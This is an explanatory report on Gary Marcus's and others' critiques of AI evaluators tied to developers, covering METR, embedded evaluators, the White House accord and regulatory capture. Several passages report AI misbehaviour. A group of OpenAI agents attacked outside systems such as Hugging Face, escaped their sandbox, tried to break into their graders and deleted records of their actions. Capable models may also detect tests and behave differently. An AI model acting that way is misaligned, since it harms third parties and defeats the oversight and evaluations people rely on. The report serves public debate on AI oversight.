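# Gary Marcus's critique of AI evaluators with ties to developers: independence, regulatory capture and the alternatives

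## Outside evaluators of AI and the dispute of 2026

A third-party AI evaluator is an outside organisation that tests an AI company's models or examines its safety practices. Such organisations have worked with the companies that train and sell the most advanced models since before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also began to give evaluators access to their internal systems, which both companies present as a check on themselves. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, is among those who object that an evaluator who depends on a company's cooperation cannot replace regulation.

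### Testing a model before its release

Suppose a developer wants to know how a new chatbot will answer questions about medicines before releasing it. Most people who ask for the right dose of a drug mean no harm, but a wrong answer could injure them. An evaluator writes a few hundred such questions, gives them to the model and grades each answer by whether a pharmacist would accept it. If the new model passes 97% of the time and its predecessor passed 90%, the developer has some reason to call the new one safer.

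The drug question comes from Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a guide to designing such tests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the results to decide whether a model is ready for release, which safeguards it needs and what the next round of safety training should address. The company concedes that a safety claim can be no sounder than the evaluation behind it. This limits what such claims can establish, since a few hundred questions leave out many others.

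Other evaluations measure what a model can do when given a dangerous task, such as breaking into a computer network. A good score may mislead here too, because a capable model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Evaluators then have to guess how it would act when it does not detect a test. Researchers described this difficulty in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

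Developers run many of these tests themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry association, says outsiders can confirm a company's safety claims, bring an independent method and add expertise the company lacks. But as Axios observed, safety testing depends on developers' voluntary cooperation, so outsiders can do this only if the company lets them.

An evaluation is looser than an audit. An auditor examines something against a stated standard and gives an opinion that others may rely on. For example, the accountant who signs a company's annual accounts tells investors that they follow the accounting rules, and may be held responsible for that opinion. An evaluator can report that a model completed two fifths of a set of hacking tasks without saying what score should lead the developer to hold the model back.

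Full audits of AI developers in this sense are still largely a proposal. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, and 47 co-authors argued that AI systems receive less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or corporate accounts. The paper defines four levels of assurance and holds that a credible audit requires deep and secure access to information that companies keep private. Illinois will make part of this mandatory from 2028, when the largest developers must commission independent audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

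### METR and the other evaluators

The evaluator at the centre of the dispute is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, pronounced "meter"). It began as the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and became a separate nonprofit in 2023. It is small for the role it now plays, listing 27 technical and six operations staff besides its leadership and policy staff. METR studies AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, and tries to establish whether their developers are on course to lose control of them.

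METR is best known for a measurement called the time horizon. Its researchers give AI agents software tasks of varying length, estimate how long skilled people need for the same tasks, and report the task length at which an agent succeeds about half the time. METR has also tested the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their internal agents. In a 2025 experiment, it found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them, a result unfavorable to the industry.

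METR gets most of its funding from donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it makes considerable use of their models for free. This report distinguishes working relationships from commercial ties. A working relationship is any continuing arrangement between an evaluator and a developer, paid or unpaid, even if it involves only access and a promise of confidentiality. A commercial tie exists when money, or something worth money such as shares or free computing, passes between them.

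In 2024 METR stated that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and did not claim to provide meaningful oversight. It was correcting some people's belief that it had audited GPT-4. Before that model's release, OpenAI had given the team early versions to test, but the team could not fine-tune them (train them further for particular tasks) and never received the version that OpenAI eventually released. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement of the model's riskier abilities would need both fine-tuning and access to the final version.

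METR's reasons show what the early tests lacked. It described them as informal pilots or research collaborations. Under confidentiality agreements, it had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found. No one had formally agreed that its findings would affect the decision to release a model, and it lacked the access that a proper evaluation requires. Its main purpose was to develop the science of evaluation so that governments, companies or other outsiders could use the methods. METR now publishes assessments of named companies, so this statement about its early work cannot settle how to characterize its work in 2026. The reasons still suggest checking any later arrangement for access, freedom to publish, and some consequence for the developer.

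In *HELM Safety*, a Stanford project to standardise safety tests, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) pointed out that METR, Apollo Research and others had tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, but that the wider research community could not corroborate the results.

Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023, is known for testing whether models deceive the people who use or supervise them. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory in California, builds tools for examining how models behave and what goes on inside them. The UK government's AI Security Institute, a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests models and studies the tests themselves. For example, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed the scores of 192 models on eight sets of safety questions. The institute's American counterpart,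 part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, opened as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025.

Being part of government does not guarantee that an AI institute has regulatory powers or is open about its work. A speaker in a discussion published by Lawfare counted ten AI safety institutes and similar offices around the world, of which only the European Union's AI Office had regulatory powers. Kaiyom and colleagues noted that the UK institute had reported test results for five models without naming them.

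### From the Hugging Face incident to embedded evaluators

In the summer of 2026 the public learned that a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. One target was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents also tried to break into the software grading their performance. No one was hurt and the economic damage was slight, but the agents had acted together and attacked systems unrelated to their task. METR investigated their behaviour and published its findings in late August.

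Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, saw the incident as a warning to every developer, including his own company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on safety can keep up. His other reason, besides the incident, was that AI had begun to contribute heavily to building the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He thought this could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the result. He feared that within six to twelve months a group of agents no better behaved than OpenAI's, but more capable, might take over computers across the internet.

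Amodei proposed three steps: companies would admit outside evaluators, developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, and democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. He did not insist on that order, but the later steps depend on the first, because companies that promise each other to go slowly need a way to check that the others have kept their promises.

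The first step introduced the term "embedded evaluator", which has since dominated the discussion. It means a third-party evaluator whose staff have continuing access to a developer's systems and people, much as employees do. Amodei wanted these teams to check whether a company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, to report incidents, and to examine the training of models as well as the finished product. He named METR as an example and cited the precedent of bank supervision, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The comparison has an obvious weakness, since a bank does not choose its supervisor. Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to the step and called on governments to require it of other companies.

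He acknowledged that a company's own reports are not enough. Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, considered that sentence the most telling in the essay.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, replied the same day. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote, and he promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, posted that Amodei was right. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's promise included desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish.

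Objections followed within the week. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but observed that Amodei's company was winning it and asked whether the industry should police itself at all. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing evaluators were too close to the leading companies. Some of the evaluators' staff had personal or professional links to the developers. Henry Papadatos, who directs the safety organisation SaferAI, welcomed what the companies were doing but told Curi that it was "only based on their goodwill".

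Washington responded by relying on that goodwill. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact under which companies accept several layers of control, including outside evaluators. President Trump called it "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) described it as formalized industry self-regulation. The description fits, since self-regulation means rules and checks that an industry sets for itself and can withdraw. But the accord leaves room for later laws, and Amodei, who signed it, told reporters that it was only a start.

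Anthropic announced the first arrangements on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access, and the company was also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators would therefore see the material and share their evidence and conclusions with the public. The company added that evaluators should be independent, which for Anthropic includes holding no shares in the developer they assess. More broadly, independence is freedom from any interest or pressure that would give an evaluator a reason to bias its findings.

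METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed on 5 November and covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to redact material before publication and used it on most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

OpenAI announced its version on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Several safety researchers thought the access was much narrower than Altman had promised in September, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation yet existed and that it expected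 to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that the company had admitted credible evaluators without being forced to, but judged that it had not kept Altman's promise. Both judgements seem fair, and together they show the difficulty with voluntary promises, since the company making one also decides what it meant.

By then, Amodei had moved somewhat closer to his critics' position. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlined legislation that would cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and limits on the speed of development.

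### Gary Marcus and the question in dispute

Marcus is an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University. He founded the machine-learning company Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought in 2016, and later co-founded the robotics company Robust.AI. On 16 May 2023 he testified alongside Altman on AI oversight before a US Senate subcommittee. For years he has argued that the language models behind products such as ChatGPT are unreliable, and that making them larger will not by itself fix this.

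Marcus is therefore unusual among those who want stricter control of AI, many of whom expect the technology to become overwhelmingly powerful soon. He tends to doubt such forecasts, and METR's measurements have prompted some of that doubt. In May 2026 METR estimated that a new Anthropic model could complete software tasks that take people 16 hours, which alarmed some observers. Marcus thought the panic unwarranted, according to a summary in Clawdbytes' *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026). A person can doubt that the models are as capable as their makers believe and still want someone other than the makers to judge whether they are safe.

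Few people on any side object to outsiders testing models. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* does object, arguing that evaluators reverse the burden of proof, because companies may carry on until a third party shows that a particular system is dangerous, when the companies should have to show that their work is safe. Most of the disagreement is about how far the tests can be relied on. Defenders of embedded evaluators point out that these evaluators are already at work and see things that no outsider saw before. Critics fear something like regulatory capture, in which those who should oversee an industry come to serve its interests instead of the public's. They can also point to older instruments that do not depend on a company's invitation, such as legally mandated inspection, liability (a legal duty to pay for harm caused) and the recall of dangerous products. It remains an open question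 whether evaluators whom a company admits voluntarily, and could send away, can stand in for public oversight.

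## What Gary Marcus argues

Marcus thinks that AI companies should not oversee themselves. On 29 September 2026, top AI companies signed a White House accord to "self-police" development (PBS News, *Trump announces accord signed by top AI companies to 'self-police' development*, 2026). President Trump had responded to calls for stronger safeguards by saying that AI was transforming the economy and that the United States must not lose its lead over China. That evening, Marcus said on PBS NewsHour that self-regulation was "not enough" for AI safety (PBS News, *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says*, 2026).

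Marcus still sees a role for evaluators. PBS News Hour Classroom's *Should AI companies be allowed to 'self-regulate'?* (2026), a school lesson based on the interview, includes a question about when Marcus thinks the United States should establish independent evaluators, which makes sense only if he thinks it should have them. An evaluator established by the country would differ from METR, which works inside Anthropic at the company's invitation.

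The following week Marcus told Fox Business that AI would cost human lives. He considered both self-regulation and the White House's safety frameworks insufficient, according to *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026).

### What he said about the Hugging Face incident

Marcus had explained what he wanted instead in an interview on 31 August, soon after METR published its findings on OpenAI's agents. Hundreds of them had left the closed environment in which the company was testing them, and some had tried to delete records of their actions. In the interview, which Brangham and Norris published as *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, Marcus granted that the systems were becoming more powerful but put much of the blame on OpenAI. He said the company had neglected sandboxing, the basic precaution of keeping software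 under test off the internet, and had barely monitored the agents. He read out a line in which an agent described its own attack as "arguably unauthorized". He said a monitoring system should have picked that up and prompted a check.

Marcus proposed requiring companies to follow a set of practices that would change as the technology changed. He took the model from finance, where a firm that ignores best practice is in violation. He would also make companies criminally liable if they neglect the practices and cause harm. METR did not come up in the conversation, but the proposal would affect its work. If the law required adequate sandboxing, an outside investigator could report that a company had broken the law, instead of only describing what went wrong and leaving readers to decide how bad it was.

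Marcus had already written about voluntary testing in June, after a presidential executive order provided for tests of models before release. In a newsletter that Sawyer (2026) reposted as *The White House's shambolic AI policy*, he called the order "genuinely a step in the right direction". But he thought the testing was too weak because it dealt mainly with cybersecurity and companies could ignore it, which defeated its purpose. His point about companies' freedom to refuse a government scheme applies equally to embedded evaluators, since a company that can decline any test can decline those it expects to fail.

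### Who is too close to the industry

The closeness to industry that Marcus complains of is the government's. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) described the government as "too tight with industry" and without a serious plan for reducing the risks. White House officials seemed to him too close to OpenAI to take serious action. They had allowed the release of GPT-6 Astra without public comment, although in his view the model was harder to monitor than its predecessors and therefore probably riskier. As a last resort, he called for a public boycott of generative AI until companies could make it trustworthy.

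Marcus worries about AI for different reasons than many people who work on AI safety. He thinks human extinction is unlikely because people are too widely dispersed and too resilient. He worries about AI-generated pathogens, wars that begin with AI-generated disinformation, and attacks on critical infrastructure. In his view, the models are dangerous because they are unreliable and people are giving them too much power anyway.

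Marcus's worry about reliability affects what he could accept as evidence of safety. METR's time horizon is based on a success rate of about half. Someone who shares his worry would want to know what happens when the agent fails, and whether it can be trusted to follow an instruction every time. Even an entirely independent evaluator could measure the wrong thing from his point of view.

The charge that METR in particular is too close to a developer comes from critics other than Marcus. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered no, arguing that METR is not meaningfully independent, that it has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges added that METR would probably have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest if it were held to the standards that bind accountants.

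In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) extended the charge to the field as a whole. The paper wrote of "clearly captured evaluations" and invented a case to show how this could happen. A company offers an evaluator a job at four times his salary, plus shares, while he is assessing it. He also fears that an unflattering report would mean no further invitations, so he makes the report favorable without being asked.

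### What he asked for in 2023 and 2024

Marcus had more confidence in government when he testified in the Senate in May 2023. The senators seemed to want to act, he recalled in the boycott newsletter, but they never put anything substantial to a vote.

The hearing was unusual because a leading developer asked for regulation. PBS's *The future of AI* reported that Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away. Marcus also wanted an agency, and asked that independent scientists have access to AI systems before wide release. He said the world might eventually need a "global, international and neutral" organisation like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, but devoted to AI safety.

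CERN makes more sense as an answer to the problem of expertise than as a model for a regulator, since it runs experiments and doesn't regulate anyone. Most people who understand the most advanced AI models work for the companies that build them, and a well-funded public laboratory would give some of them another employer. Senator Richard Durbin raised this problem at the hearing when he doubted that lawmakers could respond quickly and with enough expertise.

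Senator Josh Hawley raised regulatory capture as an objection to the agency. He said that agencies usually end up controlled by those they are supposed to watch, and asked whether lawsuits might work instead. Marcus thought lawsuits would not be enough, as he recalled in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026).

In his 2024 book *Taming Silicon Valley*, Marcus wrote that AI companies want the public to bear the harm their products do "without them paying a nickel" (quoted in Hendrix, 2024, *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*). His examples of harm included political misinformation and kidnapping schemes that use cloned voices. At a Seattle event that year, covered by GeekWire, he suggested the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Federal Aviation Administration as models for regulating AI. He wanted new forms of AI that carry considerable risks to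 go through an approval process like the FDA's.

The comparison with drugs implies a demanding standard. A drug company must prove to the agency that a new medicine is safe and works before selling it, and delay costs the company money. A developer that invites METR to evaluate its model has no such burden of proof and can release the model before the evaluators finish writing their report.

Embedded evaluation meets part of what Marcus asked for in 2023, since outsiders now see some systems before the public does. He also wanted a public body to back those outsiders, and the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI still lack one.

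### Three separate complaints

Marcus's remarks on PBS and Fox Business are about self-regulation, and the 29 September accord is an example of it. Better evaluators would not satisfy him, because the companies could still end the arrangement.

Gyges and Bak-Coleman object to evaluators' ties to developers, but a law would not necessarily remove those ties. When the law requires a company to hire an accountant, for example, the company still pays the accountant. Likewise, an evaluator could be too friendly with a developer under a strict statute, or quite independent under a voluntary promise.

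In August 2026 the White House and the leading developers agreed on a voluntary framework for government review of advanced models. The administration did not publish it, and smaller developers were unhappy about that, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. Marcus (2026) attacked the secrecy in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The public cannot know what standard the officials apply. Publishing the framework would solve much of that problem, but it would not address METR's ties or the companies' freedom to abandon the accord.

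Someone could therefore welcome METR's work, want the federal framework published and still think the accord is worth very little. Marcus seems to hold a position close to this, although he has said less about METR than about the framework or the accord.

Gyges and Bak-Coleman fear that evaluators will play down the danger of AI, but some of the hostility to evaluators comes from people with the opposite worry. Curi reported attacks on evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and many of whose members fear a catastrophe caused by AI. Those ties, if they bias evaluators at all, would presumably lead them to exaggerate the danger.

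### Karpf's objection

Dave Karpf, who often dissects technology executives' manifestos, reaches a similar conclusion to Marcus's by a different argument. Marcus attributes the Hugging Face incident largely to incompetence, saying OpenAI was too arrogant to consult people who knew about security. Karpf is willing to assume that a company is competent and its chief executive sincere, and he believes Amodei means what he writes. But in his article on who should pace the frontier, Karpf observed that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share offering.

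Karpf (2026) put the objection in general terms in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writing that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned". A week earlier, before Amodei's essay appeared, Karpf (2026) had argued in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* that people inside the companies sincerely believe their warnings of doom, but that this gives nobody else a reason to believe them. Like Marcus, he doubts the industry's forecasts but still wants outside control.

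Karpf also disputed Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. He replied that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it, backed by heavy fines, and argued that the monitoring does not work without that enforcement.

Karpf then asked who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic was advertising entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf reasoned that if evaluators earn as much, the money will come from funders who are deeply invested in Anthropic. If they earn a fifth as much for similar work at the next desk, they will sooner or later apply for a job there. Either evaluation becomes a route into industry jobs, or the industry outmatches the evaluators. He thought their relationship would probably resemble that between the accounting firm Arthur Andersen and Enron, the energy company whose false accounts the firm approved.

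Karpf's argument about pay does not fully support his conclusion, because government bank supervisors also earn less than the bankers they watch, and some leave to work for banks, yet he treats bank supervision as the arrangement that works. By his own account, then, the force of law makes the difference, and low pay is a weakness of both public and private overseers. He is also guessing about motives. Some people accept lower salaries at nonprofits because they want to do the work, and METR could point to staff who have stayed.

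Karpf's more durable point is about who writes the rules. He acknowledges that Amodei has consistently called for regulation, but says Amodei has always favored rules that would give Anthropic an advantage, such as requiring competitors to adopt tests Anthropic already runs. Karpf would rather see existing agencies act, and cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who said the commission could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies to account. A rule that suits Anthropic may still be a good rule, but Karpf's objection gives legislators a reason to seek advice elsewhere as well.

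### The argument step by step

The case against relying on evaluators draws on all these critics. It can be put in five steps:

1. Evaluators depend on the developers they assess.
2. This dependence biases what they test, what they find or what they publish.
3. Even an honest finding does not oblige anyone to act on it.
4. Relying on such evaluators delays or displaces binding rules.
5. The public therefore needs regulation, liability for harm and the power to recall dangerous products.

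Marcus's statements mostly support the claim that voluntary checks bind no one and the conclusion that the public needs binding ones. The claims about dependence and bias come more from Karpf, Gyges and Bak-Coleman.

The claim that evaluators depend on developers is empirical, and its strength varies with the kind of dependence. It is weak about METR's income, since METR takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. But METR relies on developers for free computing and for access to unreleased models, so the claim is strong about its access.

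Bias is harder to establish. A list of friendships and former employers shows that an evaluator has a motive to be lenient, but not that its reports are lenient. A reader made this point in a comment on *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, writing that revolving doors are also common in financial regulation because expertise is rare, so critics should point to particular decisions that evaluators got wrong. This demand is reasonable but hard to meet when the bias is that evaluators skipped a test. Researchers could learn more by giving the same model to evaluators with and without ties to its developer and comparing their reports.

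Even when an evaluator is unbiased, the public may not see all of its findings. Anthropic's redactions, for example, limited what the public could read of METR's assessment, regardless of METR's honesty. Perfect independence also would not make the tests themselves good. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported doubts about the state of the science as well as about independence.

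Law and contract mainly determine whether findings bind anyone, and the critics have a strong case that findings made under voluntary arrangements do not. METR itself disclaimed any oversight role for its early work in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. Non-binding findings may still have some effect, since a developer may delay a release if a bad report would embarrass it or frighten its customers. But the developer makes that choice itself, and it is under most pressure to choose badly when a competitor is about to release something better.

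The claim that evaluators displace regulation is a prediction about politics, and the evidence is mixed. The administration that brokered the White House accord opposes regulating AI companies. But Amodei now wants legislation on auditing and embedded evaluators, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Some evaluators hope their work will lead to regulation. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* quotes a statement that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour may persuade people in power to propose mandatory safety measures.

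In September, when some investors praised legal liability as a reason to do without regulation, Marcus called this a false dichotomy, since aviation has both. A defender of evaluators can similarly argue that a country can have both METR working inside Anthropic and a regulator overseeing them.

Marcus's conclusion could therefore hold even if much of his argument failed. If an evaluator with no ties to developers ran excellent tests, published everything and reported that a new model would help an untrained person make a pathogen, the developer could still release the model. The case for a public power to stop the release would be just as strong, even though it no longer relied on claims about dependence or bias. It would also hold if evaluators turned out to help bring about regulation. It does require that no one is obliged to act on honest findings, and that the possible harm is serious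 enough to justify compulsion.

The conclusion is more vulnerable in its assumption that public bodies would do better. Hawley doubted this in 2023, and by September 2026 Marcus himself was describing the government as too close to the industry to act. If he is right, an agency set up by the same government might be captured too, and it could do more damage than a captured evaluator because its approval would carry the authority of the state. Even so, eight days after calling for a boycott because he had lost faith in the government, Marcus was again arguing for both regulation and liability.

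## What makes an evaluator independent, and how METR measures up

The critics' first claim is that evaluators depend on the developers they assess. An evaluator can be dependent in one respect but not in another. For example, an evaluator may refuse a developer's money but have a sister who works there, or may charge the developer a large fee but have no personal ties to its staff.

### The parts of independence

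Money is the most familiar threat to an evaluator's independence. An evaluator has a financial reason to please a developer if it collects fees from the developer, owns shares in it, or depends on donations from its shareholders. Personal ties can have the same effect, whether they come from a past job, the hope of a future one, family, friendship or a shared office. Even without financial or personal ties, an evaluator that wants access to next year's model has a reason to judge this year's favorably.

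Critics often add two tests of independence, whether the evaluator controls what it publishes and whether it can make the developer act. Both matter a great deal to the public, but an evaluator can fail both and still judge honestly. A newspaper reporter cannot close a factory, but that does not make her dependent on its owner. METR has no power over Anthropic's decisions, and its freedom to publish has varied between agreements. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review for METR but removed nothing from it.

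In October Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they assess. This goes further than a ban on shareholding, and operational independence is a demanding requirement. An evaluator that cannot do its work unless the developer grants it access would seem to depend on that developer operationally, and METR is in that position at every company it assesses.

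### What METR takes from developers

METR refuses money from developers, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it took none for its autumn assessment of Anthropic. Anthropic did supply free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. Tokens are fragments of text, often short words or parts of longer ones, and developers charge customers by the number their models read and write. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also given METR access and tokens. METR calls the free tokens "significant" and says it uses them for evaluations, research and engineering.

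It matters what METR uses the tokens for. If METR needs a million tokens to find out whether Claude can break into a network, Anthropic is only supplying the thing being tested, like a carmaker lending a car for a brake test. But when METR's engineers use a free model to write their own software, the developer is covering a cost that METR would otherwise have to pay, and METR would be worse off if the gift stopped. Gyges estimates that METR could make many millions of dollars by reselling its tokens, but is sure that it never would.

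"Commercial tie" is therefore an accurate term for METR's relationship with these developers, because the term covers free computing as well as cash. "Paid by Anthropic" would be inaccurate. On fees, METR is more independent than the auditor of a listed company, who collects a fee from the company he audits. METR could also loosen the tie by paying the ordinary price for the tokens it uses for its own research and engineering, or by publishing what they are worth so that readers could compare the gift with its budget.

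### Donors who own shares in Anthropic

Most of METR's income comes from donors, including the Audacious Project (a funding initiative at the conference organisation TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute. METR has also received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Two of these organisations have ties to early investors in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, took part in it.

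Gyges traces an indirect financial link between METR and Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving is the largest source of charitable money for work on AI, and its main funders have invested in Anthropic. Under its old name, it funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Gyges says METR has mostly cut that tie, but its recent funding includes ten million dollars from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

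In a hostile social media post, Bass (2026) drew a much stronger conclusion from the same connections. He wrote that Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, holds more than $7.7 billion in Anthropic stock and overwhelmingly funds a network of organisations around Anthropic. He concluded that METR cannot afford to see Anthropic fail and is "on Anthropic's payroll".

The payroll remark is false if it means that Anthropic pays METR. The rest describes a real incentive but exaggerates its strength. Suppose METR published a report so damaging that Anthropic lost a tenth of its value. By Bass's figure, Good Ventures would lose about $770 million on paper. This would hurt METR only if the foundation then gave less to Coefficient Giving, Coefficient Giving gave less to programmes like RAND's, and the programme chose to cut its spending on METR in particular. A donor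 who funds AI safety work out of fear of a catastrophe might also consider a damaging report money well spent.

Donors' shares in AI developers probably harm METR's credibility more than its judgement. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) imagines the same arrangement in another industry. Investors in BP and Shell fund a charity, the charity funds an organisation called Cleaner Futures, and Cleaner Futures inspects BP and Shell. Few people would accept its reports on trust, however honest its staff were. Bak-Coleman argues that independence depends partly on what a reasonable outsider would believe, so METR can't establish it through confidence in its own good faith.

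### Evaluators that charge developers

Other evaluators take fees and defend the practice. Apollo Research asks clients for fair market pay, arguing in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluation should grow into a profession like those in older industries. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the outcome, turns down grants and investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from that company's evaluation.

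These rules work well against the crudest kind of bribe. They do less to relieve the pressure to keep clients, since a client who dislikes an honest report can pay in full and hire someone else next time. METR avoids that pressure as far as fees go. But Apollo's arrangement is easier to understand, because anyone can see who pays Apollo and for what, whereas Gyges had to trace METR's money through a foundation and a research institute.

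Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed to the announcement's own concession that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is so large that losing one evaluation contract would hardly matter to it, but the two companies are also business partners. In December 2025 they announced that Accenture would train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude and help its clients adopt it, so an unfavourable report on Claude would be awkward for Accenture.

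An open letter published that same September would rule out, or nearly rule out, such an arrangement. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls on developers to use only evaluators that they neither own nor govern, that have no other significant commercial business with them, and whose pay does not depend on what they find. METR meets these conditions more easily than Accenture does, as long as free tokens don't count as significant business.

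### Friends, former employers and a shared building

METR's personal ties to developers are closer than its financial ones, and much of what outsiders know about those personal ties comes from METR itself. In a passage that Gyges quotes, METR wrote that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some employees of AI developers.

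Gyges thinks this understates the problem. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR thanked him in some of its early work, and several prominent METR employees previously held senior roles at Coefficient Giving. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people whose books he was checking would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and that the accounting firm's managers should have no such history with the client's managers either.

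People also move between evaluators and developers. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which evaluated OpenAI among others. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, appears as a contributor in the company's GPT-4o documentation, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model. One person who worked on METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time.

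An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer is more worrying than one who used to. Someone who has left OpenAI may be fond of old colleagues, but he may equally have left because he disliked what he saw, and he knows where to look for problems. Someone who hopes to join Anthropic has a plain reason to avoid offending it, because his future salary may depend on the people whose work he is judging. He can gain from a soft report even if nobody has offered him anything.

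METR has a written test for possible conflicts of interest. Staff write down the full details of the possible conflict and how the person concerned contributed to the assessment, then consider whether a reasonable outsider who read this would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The test is good, but METR applies it to itself, and people tend to think their own friendships harmless. Gyges proposes that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public, which would cost little compared with the credibility METR would gain.

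### The need to be invited back

METR depends on developers most heavily for access, and its disclosures cannot change this. METR can replace one donor with another, but only Anthropic can give it access to Anthropic's unreleased models and internal data. Gyges expects METR's staff to be well aware that Anthropic can remove them if they "don't play nice".

The threat is limited because METR has worked with five large developers and could carry on if it lost one. Anthropic has also said publicly that METR has a team inside the company. If Anthropic expelled that team after a harsh report, newspapers would report it, and many readers would assume that METR was right. METR has also shown some willingness to embarrass Anthropic by opening its autumn assessment with a notice of Anthropic's redactions.

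However, a developer can also show displeasure in less visible ways. It can answer requests slowly, narrow the next project, or invite a different evaluator to do the interesting part. None of this would make the news, and METR itself might be unsure whether it was being punished. In its letter, the forum asks developers not to retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and calls for protection against lawsuits and for funding that continues after a bad report. A promise not to retaliate is hard to enforce against such subtle forms of retaliation.

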